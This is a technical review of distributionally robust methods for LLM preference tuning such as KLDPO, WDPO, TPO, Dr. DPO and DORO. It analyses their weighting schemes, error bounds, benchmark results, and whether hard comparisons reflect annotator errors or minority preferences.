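KLDPO used temperatures of 0.05 and 0.1 on the smallest Llama model and as low as 0.005 on the larger ones. In the four-comparison batch, a temperature of 0.005 would weight the hardest comparison e^260 times as heavily as the next hardest, so training would effectively use only one comparison per batch.

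This is less extreme than it looks because β is small. The margin before scaling is h = m/β. Training starts at the reference policy, where every h is 0, so every loss is 0.69 and every comparison has the same weight. While βh stays small, the loss is approximately 0.69 − βh/2, so the weight is proportional to exp(−βh / 2τ), which is exp(−h) when β = 0.01 and τ = 0.005.

A comparison therefore has 2.7 times the weight of one whose h is 1 higher, and about 22,000 times the weight of one whose h is 10 higher. An average change of 0.01 per token can produce a gap of 10, because h sums changes in log-probability over every token of two responses, each up to 1,024 tokens long. The weights start out equal but can concentrate on a handful of comparisons during training. Xu and colleagues do not report how concentrated they became.

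The paper's appendix adds that the code gathers the losses from all processors to average them over the full batch of 128. That average cancels if the code then normalizes the weights, so gathering the losses matters only if the code also uses them for the normalization, or doesn't normalize at all. Without normalization, the weights would add up to more than they do in an ordinary average, and a low temperature would also inflate the loss.

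### Error bounds

Xu and colleagues bound the distance between the parameters θ_n learned from n comparisons and the parameters θ that unlimited data would give. They assume a log-linear policy. For WDPO, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ_n − θ‖² ≤ sqrt(8K² log(2/δ) / (γ²λ²n)).

K is the highest possible DPO loss, and γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. The constant λ measures how well the comparisons cover all directions of the parameters, and this coverage must hold under every distribution in the uncertainty set. The inequality bounds the squared error, so the bound on the error itself shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4). KLDPO has the same rate, while ordinary DPO achieves n^(−1/2). Halving the error bound takes 16 times as many comparisons for the robust methods and four times as many for DPO.

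The slower rate comes from the proof technique. The difference between the worst-case loss on the sample and on unlimited data shrinks as n^(−1/2), and the proof converts this difference into a distance between parameters. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the bound on the distance shrinks only as n^(−1/4). For ordinary DPO, Xu and colleagues avoid this conversion by bounding the gradient of the loss at the best parameters. This method doesn't work for the robust loss because the worst-case distribution changes with the parameters. They say it is an open question whether the rate can be improved.

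*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) reaches a rate of n^(−1/2) with both KL and Wasserstein uncertainty sets, but for a different loss. The method fits differences in reward by regression, so its loss is quadratic in the change to the policy's log-probabilities, which lets the proof bound the gradient directly. Whether the DPO loss can reach the same rate remains open.

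The WDPO proof also has a gap. It bounds the difference in loss for one fixed set of parameters and then applies this bound to θ_n, which depends on the sample. The bound would have to hold for all parameter values at once, which normally adds a factor that depends on the number of parameters, d. Jian and Yang include such a factor in the corresponding theorem for TPO and still obtain a rate of n^(−1/4), so the rate for WDPO probably still holds.

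The constants are a bigger obstacle than the rate. With β = 0.01 as in the Llama experiments, parameter vectors no longer than 1, a generous λ of 1 and 95% confidence, the WDPO bound exceeds 2, the largest possible distance between two such vectors, until n reaches about 1.5 billion. The KLDPO bound contains a factor exp(L/τ_min) under the root, where L is the highest loss and τ_min the lowest temperature. Since L is at least 0.69, a temperature of 0.005 makes this factor at least 10^60. The theorems show how the error scales with more data but not how large it is in the experiments.

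### Tests with shifted rewards

Xu and colleagues use reward models in place of annotators, so they can change the preferences between training and testing. Their first experiments use GPT-2 and a dataset of texts labelled by emotion. A classifier scores each text for anger and fear, and a mixture of the two scores determines which of two completions is better. The mixture is either a weighted sum, α · anger + (1 − α) · fear, or the corresponding weighted product. Training uses α = 0.1, so the labels mostly reward fear, and testing raises α to give anger more weight.

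DPO did well near the training mixture but much worse as the test preferences shifted to anger. KLDPO and WDPO stayed stable across the range and beat DPO under shift. Xu and colleagues report these results only in charts.

It is not obvious why reweighting should help here, since all the labels come from one mixture and there is no minority who prefer anger whose comparisons KLDPO could upweight. The robust policies may have learned less of the preference for fear and stayed closer to the reference policy, which would also make them less sensitive to the shift. Measuring how far each policy moved from the reference would help test this explanation, but the paper does not report this.

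The second set uses ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 objectives such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset, with labels from an equal mixture of two objectives. They did this for three pairs of objectives and scored each tuned model on five measures, most of which were not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures for all three pairs.

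Robust training normally gives up some performance on the training distribution in return for protection elsewhere. Here the robust methods beat DPO on every objective, including those that determined the labels, which suggests that the DPO baseline was generally weak. All models in this test trained for four epochs (passes over the data), but in the leaderboard experiments below, Xu and colleagues found that DPO on the same model did best after two.

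### Robustness or less drift?

The third set is the easiest to compare with other work. For each HelpSteer2 prompt, Xu and colleagues sampled ten responses from the model, scored them with ArmoRM, and paired the best with the worst. They then tested the tuned models on the OpenLLM Leaderboard v2, a collection of public benchmarks. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a share of the maximum score.

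| Benchmark | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| MATH (hard competition problems) | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| MUSR (reasoning over long stories) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

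KLDPO gains 10 to 13 points on IFEval and about 20 on MATH, and loses 8 to 10 on MUSR. The MUSR losses come almost entirely from two of its three parts, object placements and team allocation. On the 3-billion-parameter model, KLDPO also scores higher than DPO on IFEval (0.74 versus 0.55) and MATH (0.19 versus 0.08), with no real change on MUSR. The gains are smaller on the 1-billion-parameter model, where KLDPO raises IFEval from 0.48 to at most 0.56 and leaves MATH at 0.08.

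WDPO did worse than KLDPO on the 3-billion-parameter model, scoring 0.62 on IFEval and 0.06 on MATH. Xu and colleagues did not test WDPO on the largest model because it needs a second gradient computation at every step. They report no error bars for these results.

The leaderboard measures whether a model can follow instructions and solve problems, not whether its answers match anyone's preferences, and the model could already do most of this before preference tuning. A score of 0.03 on MATH may therefore mean that DPO damaged the model and that KLDPO damaged it less. Checking this requires the untuned model's scores, which Xu and colleagues leave out of their table.

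Other sources give rough figures for the untuned model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, lists Llama 3.1-8B at 23% on the hardest level of MATH. Accenture's *llama 3.1 8b instruct*, a catalogue page for developers, gives the instruction-tuned version 80.4 on IFEval. These scores come from different test set-ups, and Epoch AI's entry does not specify the instruction-tuned version, so small differences are not meaningful. The differences here are large, though. On MATH, KLDPO roughly matches the untuned model, while the DPO model has lost almost all of its ability. On IFEval, KLDPO scores between DPO and the untuned model.

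The results therefore seem to reflect reduced drift from the starting model more than robustness to new preferences. DPO's scores also fell with more training. On the 8-billion-parameter model, its IFEval score dropped from 0.62 after two epochs to 0.53 after four. The weak penalty for moving away from the reference policy probably contributed. With β at 0.01, a reward lead of 1 multiplies a response's odds by e^100 in the closed-form solution.

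The weights may explain why KLDPO drifts less. With β at 0.01, the DPO loss is almost a straight line for any realistic h. Its slope is 0.5 at h = 0 and 0.475 at h = 10, so DPO keeps pushing apart responses it has already separated. KLDPO takes nearly all the weight off those pairs. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it does not account for the MUSR result unless the untuned model also scored around 0.35 there. A fair test would compare KLDPO with DPO runs that use a larger β or stop before the second epoch, with all runs at the same divergence from the reference policy.

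Keeping a model's existing abilities is useful in itself, but developers who want only that could first try a stronger penalty or a shorter training run, which are both simpler than a worst-case objective.

### Total variation in minibatches

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation separately at each stage of training. Its algorithm for reward models draws a batch, finds the weights within the radius that give the highest loss, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Finding the weights takes little compute because sorting the losses is enough. The DPO version does the same with the policy's loss.

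For policy optimization after reward modelling, the adversary reweights prompts. The algorithm samples an answer from the current policy to each prompt in the batch, computes its reward minus the KL penalty, and puts more weight on the prompts with the lowest values. The update uses natural policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. The adversary's weights apply to both the gradient and the matrix used to measure this change.

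Reweighting prompts at this stage should matter less than reweighting comparisons when fitting rewards. By the argument Ramesh and colleagues make about groups, the weights can change the outcome only if the policy cannot fit every prompt or training stops early. The weights do matter in Mandal and colleagues' theory, because they analyse log-linear policies, in which prompts share parameters.

Finding the worst weights within a batch biases the estimate of the worst-case loss downward, because a small batch often misses the hardest comparison. In the four-comparison example, the worst-case loss at a radius of 0.25 is 1.25. Finding the worst weights separately for each of the six possible pairs gives an average loss of 1.03.

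Mandal and colleagues bound this bias for total variation. It shrinks in proportion to sqrt(log n / n), where n is the batch size, and the bound follows an approach that Levy and colleagues had developed for the chi-square distance. For a linear reward model, the expected worst-case loss comes within order ε of the lowest possible value if training runs for about 1/ε² steps and the batch size satisfies

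n / log n ≥ C · F² (1 + 2ρ)² / ε²,

where F limits the size of the reward parameters and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. With C = 1, F = 1, a radius of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the batch would need about 1,000 comparisons, roughly eight times as many as in the Llama runs of Xu and colleagues.

| Stage | Number of steps | Batch size (up to logarithmic factors) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
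| Policy optimization | log(1/ε) | 1/ε⁴ |
| DPO | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |

Halving ε thus multiplies the total number of comparisons needed by about 16 for both the reward model and DPO. These guarantees concern the worst-case loss and account for the training algorithm, whereas Xu and colleagues bound the parameter error and assume that training finds the exact minimum.

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct on the Unified-Feedback dataset and tested them on two others, HHH-Alignment and MT Bench. Robust training made the reward models more accurate on average on the new data, and markedly so on reasoning tasks. The robust versions of policy optimization also did better. This tests distribution shift more directly than the leaderboard does, since the test data differ from the training data and do contain preferences. How much accuracy the method loses on the original data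 depends on the radius, which they varied.

### Separate radii for groups, prompts and labels

KLDPO and WDPO each use a single radius to cover every kind of shift. Jian and Yang argue that this ignores the structure of real shifts. Their method, TPO, nests three adversaries. The innermost one can flip each comparison's label with a limited probability, which adds a penalty on confident margins. The middle one alters the prompts within a group, and the outer one reweights the groups. The candidate responses stay fixed because developers have already collected them.

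The middle adversary resembles WDPO's, but it searches for the worst disturbance of the prompt's embedding instead of adding a gradient penalty. Each disturbance carries a penalty scaled by γ, so a higher γ keeps the disturbances smaller. The outer adversary is equivalent to a total variation adversary. The groups have no natural distance between them, so Jian and Yang treat any two different groups as equally far apart, which makes the Wasserstein distance equal to the share of weight that moves.

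Each adversary has its own radius and uses all of it regardless of what the others do. Developers can therefore protect against rewording without also protecting against noisy labels. But they have to choose more radii, and a policy that guards against all three worst cases at once may be more cautious than any likely shift requires. The outer level also needs groups, whether recorded or inferred.

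Jian and Yang prove a bound on the parameter error that shrinks in proportion to n_min^(−1/4), where n_min is the number of comparisons in the smallest group. If that group has 5% of the data, the bound is about twice as large as it would be if n_min were the size of the full dataset. The theorem assumes a fixed penalty γ for perturbing a prompt, not a fixed radius, so it covers the training objective but not the original problem, in which the radius is given.

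Jian and Yang report that TPO performs better than or competitively with DPO and the other robust methods under several kinds of shift. However, perturbing the prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points in a test where only the group proportions had changed, so the gain did not come from matching the adversary to the shift. The perturbation may have acted as ordinary regularization, which helps a small model whatever changes at test time.

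## Are the hardest comparisons errors or minority preferences?

KLDPO and the total variation methods give more weight to comparisons that the policy orders differently from the annotator. Some of these come from people with unusual preferences, and others are mistakes by annotators who clicked the wrong button or skimmed a long response. Researchers worried about mistakes have proposed lowering the weight of the hardest comparisons instead. Both approaches rely on the loss, which is the same whether a recorded choice was a mistake or a firm preference.

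### What pessimistic weights do to a wrong label

Flipping a comparison with margin m raises its loss by m, so with KL weights at temperature τ the flipped comparison gets exp(m/τ) times the weight of the correct one. Suppose everyone prefers response A, annotators record the wrong choice 20% of the time, and the policy has the same margin in favour of A on every prompt. The table shows the wrong labels' share of the total weight. The last column uses Dr. DPO, the optimistic method described below.

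| Margin | Plain average | Pessimistic KL weights, τ = 1 | Optimistic weights, β' = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 20% | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 20% | 83% | 1% |

As the policy learns the right answers, pessimistic training puts more weight on mislabeled comparisons, which pull the policy back towards indifference between the two responses.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed this effect in ordinary classification in *DORO*. They trained small neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Two DRO methods were unstable and less accurate than training on average loss. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 with the highest loss under average-loss training. Both DRO methods became stable and accurate on the remaining data. Flipping 20% of the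 remaining labels hurt average-loss training only slightly, but it made the DRO methods unstable again and much less accurate.

The flipped labels were errors, but some of the 1,000 examples removed earlier may have been correctly labelled people whom the model fitted badly.

### Dr. DPO and the best case

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO, short for "Distributionally Robustifying DPO". Later papers also class it as a DRO method, among them *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026). Its objective for a fixed policy is

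maximize over Q: E_Q[log sigmoid(m)], with Q within a given radius of the training distribution.

Since log sigmoid(m) is minus the DPO loss, the distribution Q that maximizes it has the lowest expected loss in the set. A worst-case adversary would choose the distribution with the highest. With KL divergence, the weights and the training loss are

w_i ∝ exp(−l_i / β') and loss = −β' · log(average of exp(−l_i / β')),

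where l_i is the DPO loss of comparison i and β' is a new parameter, separate from the KL penalty β. A low β' removes nearly all the weight from high-loss comparisons, and a very high β' gives ordinary DPO. By Jensen's inequality, the average of exp(−l_i/β') is at least exp(−average loss/β'), so the Dr. DPO loss never exceeds the average loss. A worst-case loss can never be lower than the average, because the training distribution is itself in the set.

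In the batch with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 2.0, β' = 1 gives weights of about 0.40, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.06, and the loss is 0.56 instead of the average of 0.775. Pessimistic KL weighting at the same temperature gave the hardest comparison a weight of 0.62.

When β' = 1, each comparison's weight is proportional to sigmoid(m), the probability that the policy gives to the recorded choice. The slope of the DPO loss contributes a factor of 1 − sigmoid(m), so a comparison's pull on the policy is proportional to

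sigmoid(m) · (1 − sigmoid(m)).

This product is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and about 0.10 at margins of 2 and −2, so Dr. DPO trains hardest on comparisons where the policy is undecided, while DPO trains hardest on those the policy gets confidently wrong.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe their reweighting as worst-case. In their example, a correct comparison has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a flipped one −1.0. With β' = 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the correct comparison, and the total rises from −1.1 unweighted to −0.2. They call the result a worst-case distribution because the total is greater, but a greater log-likelihood means a lower loss.

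The same reversal affects their theorem, which is meant to show that the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under an ideal distribution with correct rankings. The proof bounds the log-likelihood from above, then drops a minus sign and presents the result as an upper bound on the loss. With the correct sign, the Dr. DPO loss minus a term for the radius is a lower bound on the loss under the ideal distribution, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy performs well under any distribution in the set.

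Dr. DPO can still be a sensible way to handle errors, but it assumes that the policy's current ordering is usually right. Developers who choose it because of the word "robust" and expect it to protect a minority will instead reduce that minority's influence on the policy.

### The test with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, each with two final responses and a human choice between them. They used the open model Pythia-2.8B, with β = 0.1 and β' = 1. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses at random in up to 40% of the training comparisons. Accuracy is measured on the test comparisons. The win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's answer to the dataset's preferred response. All figures are in percent.

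| Labels flipped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, Dr. DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.63 | 66.22 | 54.36 | 56.67 |
| 10% | 62.27 | 65.38 | | |
| 20% | 61.28 | 64.19 | | |
| 30% | 58.54 | 62.65 | | |
| 40% | 55.23 | 58.83 | 49.00 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO was more accurate than DPO at every noise level, but most of its lead was there before Wu and colleagues flipped any labels. It led by 2.6 points with no labels flipped and by 3.6 points with 40% flipped. Over that range, DPO lost 8.4 points of accuracy and Dr. DPO lost 7.4.

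Wu and colleagues interpret the method's lead on unmodified data as a sign that HH already contains errors. It could equally mean that HH contains real disagreement, since a method that discounts dissenting choices would do so whether they were errors or sincere preferences. Accuracy on a pooled test set can't distinguish the two explanations, because it mostly measures agreement with the majority.

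Dr. DPO also beat DPO in the other tests with no added flips. With Llama 2-13B, a larger open model, its win rate was 63.67%, against 59.05% for DPO. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, it led by 17 to 25 points at the four lowest of five sampling temperatures.

Wu and colleagues do not explain an oddity in their HH win rates. Dr. DPO won more often when 40% of its training labels were flipped than when none were, although its accuracy fell by more than seven points. This happened in both of their measurements. In the second, at a temperature of 0.7, its win rate rose from 53.62% to 56.71%. IPO's win rate also rose in the second measurement, from 51.20% to 52.39%, and the win rate of rDPO, a DPO variant designed for label errors, rose in the first, from 52.15% to 53.54%. DPO's win rate fell by five points in the first measurement but was nearly unchanged in the second, at 48.30% without flips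 and 48.49% with them.

Some of this could be chance. With 300 test prompts, for example, each win rate would have a standard error of about three points. The second measurement does not rule out chance if it used the same trained models.

Label noise may also act as regularization. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, flipped labels slowed the policy's drift from the reference policy, and a policy that drifts less may write better answers even though it predicts annotators' choices less well. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), the test accuracy of one DPO variant rose slightly as noise increased, which the paper also attributes to regularization. But that variant's win rate fell with more noise, so this does not replicate the rise for Dr. DPO.

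A third possibility is that GPT-4 and the HH annotators judge responses by different criteria, in which case training that follows the annotators less closely could produce responses that GPT-4 rates higher. Repeating the experiment with several training runs and human judges would help separate these explanations. Until then, the win rate at 40% is weak evidence that Dr. DPO is robust to noise.

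Flipping labels at random is a standard test for such methods. For instance, *PLC-DPO* (2026) flips the labels on up to 30% of the pairs in another dataset. These flips create only errors, so the test can't show whether a method suppresses minority preferences.

### Two populations, the same data

Two hypothetical populations of annotators compare the same pair of responses, A and B. In the first, everyone prefers A, but annotators record the wrong choice 20% of the time. In the second, 80% of annotators always choose A and 20% always choose B, with no errors. If each annotator makes one anonymous choice, both populations produce the same data, with 80% of choices for A. An objective that uses only these data must return the same policy for both populations.

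The formulas above show which policy each method returns. Training stops changing the margin when the weighted pulls towards A and B balance. If a share p of the choices are for A, the fitted odds for A are

(p / (1 − p))^k,

with k = 1 for average training, k = τ/(τ + 1) for pessimistic KL weights and k = β'/(β' − 1) for Dr. DPO when β' is above 1. At β' = 1, the pulls never balance. The pull towards A is four times the pull towards B at every margin, so the margin keeps growing until training stops.

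| Training | Fitted preference for A | Loss of those who prefer A | Loss of the 20%, if they prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, τ = 1 | 67% | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Average | 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Dr. DPO, β' = 2 | 94% | 0.06 | 2.83 |
| Dr. DPO, β' = 1 | approaches 100% | approaches 0 | grows without limit |

If the 20% are errors, only the third column matters, and Dr. DPO is best because it recovers what everyone prefers. If they are a minority's preferences, Dr. DPO removes nearly all of that minority's influence. Pessimistic training gives the minority more influence, but it increases the influence of errors by the same amount.

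*What Does Disagreement Mean?* generalizes this argument to any mixture of errors, stable disagreement and lack of preference. If two populations produce the same anonymous data, any test that uses only those data will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

A cluster of dissenting choices on one topic could reflect either a minority preference or a question that annotators find hard. Given many prompts, such a cluster would suggest a minority preference if the error rate were the same on every prompt, because errors would then be spread randomly across topics. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that the error rate typically varies, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement.

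Some noise-robust methods treat minority preferences as errors by assumption. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) follows what it calls standard practice and assumes that the true probability of preferring the better response is 1, so every choice of the other response is an error by definition. Kim and colleagues list human subjectivity as a source of noise, alongside the mistakes of language models used as judges. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a distinction that these definitions miss, counting disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines as noise and disagreement that comes from annotators' beliefs and experience as signal.

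### What separates errors from preferences

Asking the same annotator about the same pair twice separates errors from minority preferences. If all annotators prefer the same response but mistakenly pick the other 20% of the time, independently on each try, an annotator's two answers differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If 20% of annotators consistently prefer the other response, an annotator's two answers never differ. Two different annotators disagree 32% of the time either way, so extra votes from different anonymous people can't distinguish the two cases.

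*What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves in general that the rate at which different annotators disagree on a question, minus the rate at which annotators disagree with themselves, equals τ_q/2. Here τ_q is the variance between annotators in their average score on the question, with a choice of A scored as +1 and a choice of B as −1 (it is unrelated to the temperature τ). In the second population, τ_q is 0.64, so the difference is 0.32.

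A third population would also choose A 80% of the time. In it, 60% of annotators prefer A, and the other 40% have no preference and pick at random when the form requires a choice.

| Source of the 20% | Two annotators disagree | One annotator disagrees with their earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 32% | 32% |
| A consistent minority | 32% | 0% |
| 40% with no preference | 32% | 20% |

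A mixture of errors and minority preferences could also give 20% in the last column. Identifying people with no preference requires a "no preference" option on the form.

The number of repeats needed depends on the question, and reliably classifying a single comparison takes too many to be practical. For 95% confidence, when the quantities lie 0.1 from the decision thresholds, the paper's guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 single choices. Its simulations needed at most 64 repeats per comparison, but they also used 512 single choices for each.

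Estimating the average error rate of a whole dataset takes far fewer repeated labels. If 1,000 comparisons are each repeated once and 20% of the answers change, the standard error of that rate is about 1.3 points. Developers could then tell whether most of the disagreement is unstable, but not which comparisons are errors. The estimate assumes that the two answers are independent. Annotators who remember their first answer will repeat its mistakes, making errors look like stable preferences.

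Annotator identifiers provide similar information without repeating questions, if each annotator judges several comparisons of the same kind. Suppose each annotator chooses between brief and detailed answers ten times, and 20% of all choices go against the majority. If these are random errors, an annotator goes against the majority about twice, and the chance of doing so all ten times is about one in ten million. If they come from a consistent minority, one annotator in five goes against the majority every time. The clustering methods of Chakraborty and colleagues and of Chidambaram and colleagues rely on this pattern.

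Annotators can disagree consistently because they interpret a criterion differently, even if they share the same values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will be consistent, so their disagreement will pass a repeat test as a real preference, although clearer instructions might remove it.

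### How much disagreement is error?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports one of the largest estimates of label noise. It used Cleanlab, which looks for probable labelling errors by finding labels that conflict with a model's predictions, and flagged 125,334 of the 321,600 comparisons in HH (38.97%) as potentially noisy. This method would flag a consistent minority's preferences as well as errors. The 38.97% figure is also close to the 36% of HH test comparisons that Wu and colleagues' DPO policy ordered differently from the annotators, so much of it may reflect how hard HH choices are to predict.

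Ghafouri and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared ratings by the same person. They searched two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of near-identical items that one person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found that 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673).

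In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical. One annotator rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the annotator had no real opinion in 25 of these cases (57%) and had formed one on the spot in 14 (32%). They attributed four to task confusion and one to a real but unsettled view. These percentages cover only ratings that had changed by 15 points or more, so they don't show how often disagreement in general comes from a lack of opinion.

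PRISM's figures are hard to reconcile. The mean difference over all 683 pairs was 23.7 points, yet 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15. For both to be true, the inconsistent pairs would have to differ by at least about 59 points on average, compared with 35 points for the 44 identical ones. The 19.9% share of inconsistent pairs may therefore be too low. Neither share applies directly to comparisons, because choosing between two responses can be easier than giving a score, and a 15-point change in a score need not reverse a choice.

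In PluriHarms, inconsistency was related to harm ratings: annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable answers bias the data towards permissive judgements. But filtering out annotators who give them may also remove a more permissive view of harm. Part of the correlation between inconsistency and permissiveness could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic and ideological variables explained almost none of the inconsistency, which makes it less likely that filtering disproportionately removes a recognizable group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward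 model.

Other evidence suggests that much disagreement has causes other than carelessness. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that disagreement in preference datasets often comes from underspecified tasks, differences in response style or refusals to answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as more people rated each item. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record how much of each response annotators read, and found no link between reading less and disagreeing more.

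These studies establish that errors and real disagreement are both common, but they don't give the proportions for any standard comparison dataset. Few datasets have the annotations needed to calculate them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that PRISM never has two annotators rate the same item, and that HelpSteer2, which Xu and colleagues used for their Llama experiments, does not identify its annotators. MultiPref is better, with two crowdworkers and two experts for each of 10,461 comparisons, but each person judges a comparison only once, so the data can't show how often they would change their mind.

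### Combining the two directions

Hashimoto and colleagues had asked whether one method could protect unknown groups and resist outliers at the same time. Zhai and colleagues answered yes with DORO (Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization), which works in two steps on each batch:

1. Drop the share ε of examples with the highest loss.
2. Apply a pessimistic DRO objective to the rest.

In the four-comparison batch, setting ε = 0.25 drops the comparison with a loss of 2.0. KL weights at a temperature of 1 would then give the other three about 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. The greatest weight falls on the comparison with a loss of 0.7, the second-hardest in the batch. Zhai and colleagues used two other uncertainty sets, based on the chi-square distance and on CVaR, which averages the loss over the worst share of the data.

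The table shows their test accuracies in percent for the chi-square version, with the average first and the worst group second. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and CivilComments contains online comments labelled for toxicity.

| Dataset | Average training | DRO | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 67.9 / 67.3 | 69.6 / 69.2 |
| CelebA | 95.0 / 53.9 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 82.2 / 68.3 |
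| CivilComments | 92.0 / 64.6 | 90.1 / 65.6 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

Zhai and colleagues say that DORO consistently improves both the average and the worst-group accuracy of DRO, but its average accuracy on CelebA was 1.7 points lower than DRO's. The worst-group gains on the two larger datasets, 0.5 and 1.6 points, are within the 95% confidence intervals. The CVaR version gained more, raising worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% on CelebA and from 63.9% to 68.0% on CivilComments.

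DORO assumes that errors have higher losses than examples from minority groups. On CelebA, it performed best when it dropped the 0.5% of examples with the highest losses (ε = 0.5%), while the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data. If the hardest examples had all come from that group, DORO would have dropped more than half of it.

The assumption is much less plausible for preference data. If 20% of the comparisons are errors, removing them requires an ε of 20%, which is enough to remove an entire minority of that size. In the two populations above, the errors and the minority choices have identical losses.

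Zhai and colleagues' theoretical guarantee also weakens at such rates. Their bound on the worst group's loss includes the term 3σ/α · sqrt(ε/(1 − ε)), where α is the share of the smallest group and σ is an upper limit on the root mean square of the loss. With α and ε both at 20%, this term is 7.5σ. An indifferent policy has a DPO loss of 0.69 for every group, but the bound is at least 5.2.

DORO still needed group labels because Zhai and colleagues selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and none of the label-free alternatives they tried worked satisfactorily. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that DORO has no formal convergence guarantee and that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a smoother DRO method, which therefore also relies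 on high losses to identify outliers.

A combination would be more promising if groups were recorded. Zhai and colleagues suggest extending their idea to group DRO but leave the design to later work. One version would drop the hardest comparisons within each group and then favour the group that does worst. In the 80/20 example from the start, where each group goes against its usual choice one time in ten, the average policy finds every choice of B hard. Dropping the hardest tenth of the pooled data would therefore remove only choices of B, most of them from the minority. If the policy sees the group labels, dropping the hardest tenth within each group instead removes that group's unusual choices and keeps the minority's usual preference. This handles errors well if they are rare within every group, but the dropped choices may come from a smaller minority inside the group.

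## Can the worst case be taken over the label alone?

Reweighting methods require a choice about whether a high-loss comparison should get more weight or less. Other methods weight every comparison equally and treat only the label, meaning which of the two responses the annotator prefers, as uncertain. This makes them easy to compare with one another, and methods described as robust can have opposite effects. Most of the objectives below make the policy less confident than DPO does, but one makes it more confident.

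### One identity, four losses

The ratio of sigmoid(m) to sigmoid(−m) is e^m. Taking logarithms gives log sigmoid(m) − log sigmoid(−m) = m, and therefore

L(−m) = L(m) + m.

Suppose each recorded label is wrong with probability e. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, trains on both versions of every comparison. The recorded label gets weight 1 − e and the reversed label gets weight e:

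(1 − e) · L(m) + e · L(−m) = L(m) + e · m.

Robust DPO (rDPO), introduced by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the reversed label instead of adding it, then rescales:

[(1 − e) · L(m) − e · L(−m)] / (1 − 2e) = L(m) − e · m / (1 − 2e).

In a worst-case version, an adversary can move up to a share r of the label's probability to the other response. This raises the loss only when m is positive, so the worst-case loss is L(m) + r · max(m, 0). The table compares the four losses for e = r = 0.1.

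| Loss | Added to L(m) | At m = 2 | At m = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | nothing | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| cDPO | e · m | 0.327 | 1.927 |
| Worst-case label | r · max(m, 0) | 0.327 | 2.127 |
| rDPO | −e · m / (1 − 2e) | −0.123 | 2.377 |

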